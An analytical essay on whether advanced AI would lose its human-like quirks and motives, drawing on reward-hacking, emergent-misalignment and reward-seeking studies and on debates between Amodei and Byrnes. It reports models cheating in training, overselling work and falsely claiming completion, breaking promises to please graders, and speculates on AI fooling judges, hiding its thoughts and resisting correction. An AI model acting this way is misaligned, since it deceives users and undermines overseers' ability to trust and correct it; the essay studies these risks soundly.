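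Amodei was replying to an argument, similar to Omohundro's, that training a model to pursue many different goals inevitably teaches it to seek power. Amodei thinks this argument tacitly assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which doesn't match what his company's researchers see.

Amodei's most interesting evidence is an experiment with Anthropic's real training environments. The researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei says the model decided it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed the problem by telling the model that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the environments.

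An invented calculation shows why the instruction might matter. Suppose a model starts with 9 to 1 odds in favour of an honest persona over a dishonest one. When the rules forbid cheating, an honest character cheats 5 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 80 per cent. After one instance of cheating, the odds of the dishonest persona are

(1/9) × (0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 1.78

which is a probability of 64 per cent. If the instructions invite cheating, both characters might cheat 80 per cent of the time. The evidence then favours neither, and the probability of the dishonest persona stays at 10 per cent.

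In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI found a type of internal activity that largely controlled this kind of behaviour. In ordinary text, quotations from morally dubious characters activated it most strongly.

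If training had merely added a habit of writing bad code, the reason for the request should have made little difference. The results make more sense if the model has learned from human writing which traits go together. They don't show that it has a persona comparable to a person's character. It could have a loose collection of responses that tend to strengthen or weaken together, which would be closer to shards.

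The persona account would be weaker if training on one kind of bad behaviour stopped affecting other behaviour that people associate with it, or if the effects spread in ways that match no recognisable character. It would also be weaker if long reinforcement learning produced a persistent motive with no counterpart in human writing. The reversed biases that Kraishan measured are a mild reason for caution, because they show that a finished model's tendencies can differ sharply from those of the people whose text it learned from.

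Yudkowsky rejected this description of his side's view. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a paperclip maximiser isn't "monomaniacally" focused on paperclips, though one participant in the discussion defended Amodei against the charge of attacking a straw man. The number of motives matters less than Amodei's wording suggests, because an AI could have many motives and still have no use for people. Variety would be more reassuring if some of those motives were concern for others or reluctance to break rules, and if they stayed strong enough to restrain the rest.

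Amodei thinks AI with human-like motives could still be dangerous. Training on many stories in which AI rebels might lead a model to predict that it will rebel too. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals. It might also seek power because training gave it the personality of someone who enjoys power, without reasoning that power is useful. He expects some of the strange behaviours that training produces to be persistent and focused, and notes that models must stay coherent for longer to finish longer tasks.

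## Whether an advanced AI would shed its quirks

The forecast that an advanced AI will lose its human-like quirks and pursue a single goal rests on four premises:

- The AI's abilities are separable from its quirks.
- The quirks make it perform worse.
- Some process removes whatever makes it perform worse.
- What remains pursues one goal.

An AI that buys equipment for a hospital might pick up two human habits. Its offers stay too close to the seller's opening price, and it refuses to lie to sellers about rival quotes. Both habits cost the hospital money on some purchases, so the forecast implies that a much better buyer would have neither. But anchoring is a mistake by the AI's own standards, whereas honesty may be something it cares about, so a process that removes the anchoring could easily preserve the honesty.

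### Whether the quirks come off, and what they cost

The AI buyer's anchoring is separable from its ability if it could stop anchoring, or correct for it, and still bargain as well in the same time. Experiments on real models have had mixed results. Researchers cut Llama's biased answers by more than a quarter with almost no loss in performance, but a similar intervention badly damaged Qwen. The main reason to doubt that anchoring is separable is that a bias is often a side effect of a rule the system needs. An opening price contains real information about what a scanner is worth, and a buyer that ignored it would have to work out every price from scratch.

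If its tasks stay the same, an advanced AI will have enough computing power to do that work, as defenders of the forecast can point out. But people usually give more capable systems harder jobs, so computation may stay scarce no matter how much there is. The letter-sorting machine could drop its quick reading if it ran twice as fast, but not if it also had twice as many letters to sort.

Whether a quirk makes an AI perform worse depends on who is measuring. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects. The models often oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. If the researcher asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

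The essay mainly attributes overselling to the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't tell that part of a project is missing, a model scores higher by skipping the part it might get wrong and not mentioning it. Training then doesn't discourage overselling, even though it harms the user.

Better grading would help. The essay gives about a 70 per cent chance that this behaviour will be much rarer within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that it will have almost disappeared. But according to the essay, similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. If that is right, we should expect improvement to remove the quirks that are easy to catch, which may not be the ones that matter most.

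### What reinforcement learning removes

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring attempts and weakens the rest. Biologists have long described natural selection with the Price equation, and researchers now use it for AI training too. In a simplified version, where each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward,

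change in a trait's frequency = p × (1 − p) × d ÷ average reward

where p is the share of attempts that show the trait and d is how much more those attempts earn on average.

Suppose the hospital's AI thanks the seller in half of its practice negotiations. Those negotiations earn an average reward of 0.62, and the others earn 0.58. After one round of training, the share in which it says thank you rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.017, to 51.7 per cent. If the gap lasted for 50 rounds, the share would reach about 97 per cent. This could happen even if saying thank you didn't help, because the AI may happen to be politer when it has prepared well, and the preparation may be what earns the reward.

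*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a small artificial system. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, and the researchers varied how strongly an added trait correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the changes closely matched the Price equation. So reinforcement learning can spread or remove a quirk that neither helps nor harms performance.

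Reinforcement learning can also fail to remove quirks that lower the reward. If the AI never varies its behaviour, p is 1 and the change is zero, however much reward it is losing. A habit is therefore hard to remove if human text has ingrained it so deeply that the model never tries anything else. Quirks that lower the reward only slightly, like the shop AI's politeness, also take a long time to remove. If thanking sellers lowered the reward by 0.0001, halving the odds of it would take more than 4,000 rounds. And a trait that appears in 1 per cent of attempts changes about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them, so a model's habits before reinforcement learning can strongly affect the habits it has afterwards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" effects.

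A defender of the forecast could reasonably reply that varied training should remove quirks, because a quirk that goes along with success in one kind of task should go along with failure in another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

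More varied training gives a narrow habit fewer chances to be reinforced. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across its training environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment can help in 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but in only ten attempts if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In a separate toy model, *Physics of RL* found that reasoning about reward could dominate after training even if it was very rare beforehand, as long as the training was varied enough.

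But "do what the user meant" and "check your work" are also useful in nearly every environment. Seeking reward does better than these only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Varied training is therefore a reason to expect general strategies, but not to expect reward-seeking in particular unless the grading is flawed.

There is some evidence that this happens. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A model's behaviour rarely shows whether it is trying to please its grader or its developers, because the same behaviour usually satisfies both. The team therefore made copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing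 the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while others were trained on documents with those preferences swapped.

The team then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the grader's preference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

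Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on arbitrary style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the later versions hadn't just become more likely to believe whatever they read.

The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and these versions of o3 were never released as a product. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the same method on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning. If a model becomes a reward-seeker, more training may not cure it, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks and training has nothing to penalise.

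The o3 result is mixed evidence for the forecast. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise depended much more on what it thought would earn reward, the sort of loss the forecast predicts. But a model that adopts whatever preferences it attributes to its grader doesn't have one fixed objective in the ordinary sense. Højmark and colleagues also allow that a model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Redwood Research's essay similarly describes Claude as seeking to appear successful, but attributes much of this to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, without a single underlying idea of success.

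Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward good traits directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour in areas the training hadn't covered. They reproduced the improvement in one open model but got much weaker results with others.

### The sealed box

Byrnes thinks that today's language models are a poor guide to future AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI that can found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and he knows of only two explanations for how it finds the right ones. One is imitation, in which the AI learns to do what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI aims for certain outcomes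 and searches for actions that bring them about.

In his view, language models get almost all of their ability from imitation, and they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. An experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B, gives this some support. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran the versions from before and after reinforcement learning together, and replaced only a few of the earlier version's choices with the later version's. This combination solved 18.98 per cent of a set of problems on the first try, compared with 19.77 per cent for the later version alone. Reinforcement learning seems to have mostly redirected abilities the model already had.

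Byrnes argues that consequentialism makes an AI ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. An algorithm that looks for any effective means to an end will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He argues that only this kind of search can take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He expects someone to either build it into language models or invent a different kind of AI that has it, and he expects the result to be ruthless in both cases.

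In the discussion under the essay, he illustrated the argument with a thought experiment. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and looking inside after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern industry without any outside teacher, and he asked whether the models could do something similar.

The models could write down what they discovered, but Byrnes doubts that notes would be enough. He compares it to asking people who have never seen linear algebra to invent the whole subject in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next. Nobody would have time to absorb the notes before the shift ended. New knowledge would therefore have to go into the models' weights through further training. If the models kept whatever ideas seemed right to them, their errors would build up, so Byrnes thinks the choice of what to keep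 must depend on some test of success. Over the centuries, more and more of the models' knowledge would have passed through that test, and the influence of human text would fade.

Suppose each century adds as much training material as the models started with. After n centuries, human text makes up

1 ÷ (1 + n)

of the total, which is 10 per cent after nine centuries and 1 per cent after 99. However, a small share of the material could still have a large influence. Models with human-like values would choose and write the material of the first century, and everything later would build on it. In the same way, a legal system may keep principles from its earliest cases long after new cases outnumber them.

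A test of success also needn't give the AI a dangerous goal. Since Byrnes wrote, AI systems have proved open conjectures, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. A proof checker provides a clear success signal, and an AI can't satisfy it by deceiving people. These results also show that AI can go well beyond the answers in its training data. But people had already posed the questions and founded the fields, whereas the models in the box would have to do both. It is much harder to write a reliable test for whether a new science or a new company is worth having, and a flawed test would reward ruthlessness.

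Several commenters thought the models could stay decent throughout. One proposed mixing the rest of the learning with further character training, which teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of person. The commenter thought it more likely than not that AI could pursue ambitious goals without being ruthless, as excellent scientists and entrepreneurs do.

Byrnes answered that character training works only because models have learned from human text, in which people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model to say it would produce a liar. The further the weights drift from human text, the less reason developers have to expect such training to work. They could instead use a fixed judge, but Byrnes thinks that strong training against it would teach the AI to fool it, while weak training would eventually fail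 to correct the AI's drift.

The commenter also pointed out that people set themselves goals within the values they already have. A doctor who wants to help patients might spend years learning to run a clinic efficiently, with clear feedback about waiting times and costs, but she changes course if she notices that patients are getting worse care. Her values limit what she learns from the success signal. Byrnes replied that nobody had explained how the equivalent would work in an AI, since a field that doesn't exist yet provides no examples to learn from and it is unclear what the training would aim at. His request for details is fair, but his own argument has a similar gap, because he hasn't shown that the test of success must also be what the AI comes to want.

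### Why evolution gave people love and curiosity

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Byrnes's view. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, yet people evolved love, curiosity and friendship instead of a single-minded wish for grandchildren. Byrnes accepts this as a challenge, because he thinks a clever enough person who cared only about having grandchildren would have at least as many as anyone else. If falling in love were a good way to have them, that person could notice this and act accordingly.

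He argues that evolution didn't produce such people because it had no way to build a ruthless desire for grandchildren into the brain, and because humans aren't good enough at long-term planning to make that desire very effective. He thinks neither limit would hold back a superintelligence trained on a clear objective.

However, the point about planning implies that for a mind of limited ability, caring about friends works better than calculating the benefits of friendship. Such motives would then be load-bearing, as a good estimate is in a route-finding program. They would be removable only in an AI that could calculate well enough to replace them, and nobody knows how capable that AI would have to be.

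One commenter argued that a deceptive AI might have to be very capable to avoid getting caught. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would have to keep up two stories at once, and would probably get caught because people are good at reading each other. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories apart is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons, which wouldn't apply to a ruthless AI. He also thinks a capable AI would recognise most tests. Examining its internal activity might reveal deception, but training against the deception found this way could teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

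### An AI that corrects itself

An AI could also remove its own quirks if it noticed them, wanted to be rid of them, and had some way of changing itself. Omohundro expected advanced AI to meet all three conditions, but an AI would correct itself by its own standards. The hospital's AI wants good equipment at a low price, so it has good reason to fix its anchoring. If it also cares about honesty, it has no more reason to remove that motive than Nora had to take a pill that would stop her caring about promises. Self-correction is therefore the process most likely to remove errors of judgement and the least likely to remove motives, though an AI might still give up a motive that conflicted with others it cared about more.

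The most practical objection is that the AI would have to find its mistakes with the same judgement that produced them. Redwood Research's essay suggests this isn't always the obstacle, since Claude could say its work was incomplete as soon as someone asked, but had apparently not learned to ask itself. The ability to notice mistakes matters more on harder problems. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that models could think for a long time, train on their conclusions, and repeat the process, and that each new model might be clever enough to recognise earlier models' mistakes. Byrnes expected the opposite, because training on a mistake makes a model more confident in it, and later reasoning builds on it.

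A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that in each round every existing mistake leads to 0.2 new ones, and that the AI then catches a share c of the total. The number of mistakes changes each round by a factor of

1.2 × (1 − c)

If the AI catches 10 per cent of its mistakes, they grow by 8 per cent per round and are about 2,200 times as common after 100 rounds. If it catches 20 per cent, they shrink by 4 per cent per round and nearly all of them eventually disappear. The turning point is about 17 per cent, so a small difference in how well an AI checks itself could decide whether it becomes more or less sensible. The share it catches will also vary between kinds of mistake. Like the Go programs, the AI could miss almost every mistake of one kind, and those would spread while the others disappeared.

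### Competition between systems

Competition removes a quirk if systems without it win more customers or resources and developers then copy those systems. A hospital choosing between two AI systems to buy its supplies would presumably pick the one that paid less. But the Price equation applies here too, and it implies that competition can only act on differences between systems. If all the leading models learned the same habit from much the same human text, no customer can choose one without it.

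Customers also choose by what they can see. According to Redwood Research's essay, AI is improving faster at making its work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. Competition would then reward overselling for the same reason training does. Competitors could offer better checks, and a customer who has lost money through an overconfident report has a good reason to pay for them.

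Whether competition would remove honesty or kindness is a separate question. One commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined a world with many AI systems in which the ruthless ones get a bad reputation. Other systems would refuse to deal with them, so the ruthless ones would do a lot of damage but never gain much power. Byrnes replied that a smart, ruthless AI would cooperate whenever that was to its advantage, so other systems would have to read its mind to know to avoid it. He also expects every superintelligence to be ruthless by default, which would leave no decent ones to form an alliance. If he is right, competition hardly matters, because training will already have made them all ruthless. If training instead produces a mix of ruthless and decent systems, a lot depends on how well people and AI systems can verify each other's motives.

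### One goal or several

Even if some process removed every quirk that lowered an AI's performance, the AI might still have many motives, because those that raised performance or made no difference would remain. It would end up with a single goal only if every other motive sometimes lowered performance and the process was strong enough to detect this. A commenter suggested to Byrnes that an AI might balance several incompatible goals, partly because human history shows that ruthless pursuit of one goal provokes others to unite against it. Byrnes answered that he was predicting ruthlessness and not the maximisation of one thing.

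So the more important issue is whether concern for others, or a reluctance to break rules, can survive alongside strong desires about the future. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. They imagine an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, but also takes pride in respecting social norms. The pessimist worries that desires about outcomes will gradually win. The AI might slowly shift the norms, without ever breaking one, until people accepted a future of nothing but drugged bliss.

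The optimist replies that an AI clever enough to shift a whole culture would notice that it was doing so, and its respect for norms would count against it. The optimist adds that a very weak desire for people's pleasure would have no effect and an extremely strong one would override everything else, so some strength in between should affect the AI's behavior without taking over. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to treat the problem as impossible in principle, although he doesn't know how to find the right balance. The range of workable strengths could be very narrow, and it might shift as the AI became more capable.

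### Unfamiliar heuristics

An AI could lose its human quirks without losing its heuristics. It might replace human heuristics with others that better suit its hardware and training, and these would cause errors of their own. In a short post, *Biased AI heuistics* [sic], the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asks what would happen if an extremely capable AI were full of heuristics that people don't share. Efficient machine learning might produce such heuristics directly, or an AI that began with human heuristics might quickly change them.

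Armstrong's example is an AI that changes its mind too fast. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, the AI should become 75 per cent confident. If it counts the evidence twice, its odds become 9 to 1 and it is 90 per cent confident. If the AI always did this, the error would be fairly easy to detect and correct. But it might count medical evidence twice and give financial evidence half its proper weight, so that financial evidence of the same strength would leave it 63 per cent confident. It might also react differently to tables, photographs and eyewitness reports. With 20 subjects and ten kinds of evidence, there could be 200 separate errors to measure, and nobody would know in advance that these were the right categories.

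A commenter objected that heuristics should make an AI easier to predict, because a heuristic takes less work than the full answer. That is true if we know the heuristic. Someone who knows which estimate a route-finding program uses can work out exactly where it will go wrong, but someone who has seen only a few of its routes may have no idea. Armstrong accepted that the commenter might be right, and thought the answer would depend on how people built the AI.

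If an AI keeps its human heuristics, we can use what psychologists have learned about people. The hospital could guess that its AI would anchor on opening prices, test for this, and hide the price until the AI had made its own estimate. If the heuristics are unfamiliar, the hospital would have to discover each weakness separately, probably after some expensive mistakes, and fixing one might not help with the others. The hospital might also trust the AI too much, because it would pass every test designed around human errors. Asking the AI the same question several times and comparing the answers would expose only the random errors.

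An AI that had lost its human motives would cause a different problem, even if it made very few mistakes. People could predict roughly what it would achieve without knowing how, just as a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win but not which moves they will play. That would be reassuring if people knew the AI's goal and approved of it. Otherwise, the AI would have a reason to resist correction, and people could no longer count on its errors to give them a chance to step in.

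If the AI instead lost its human errors but kept its human-like motives, people could predict its aims much as they predict each other's. They would still have to find out which motives it had kept, since human motives include ambition and resentment as well as honesty. It would be easiest to correct if it cared about being correctable, or was at least honest enough to report its faults. Neither trait would necessarily improve its scores, so developers can't rely on improvement alone to preserve these traits.
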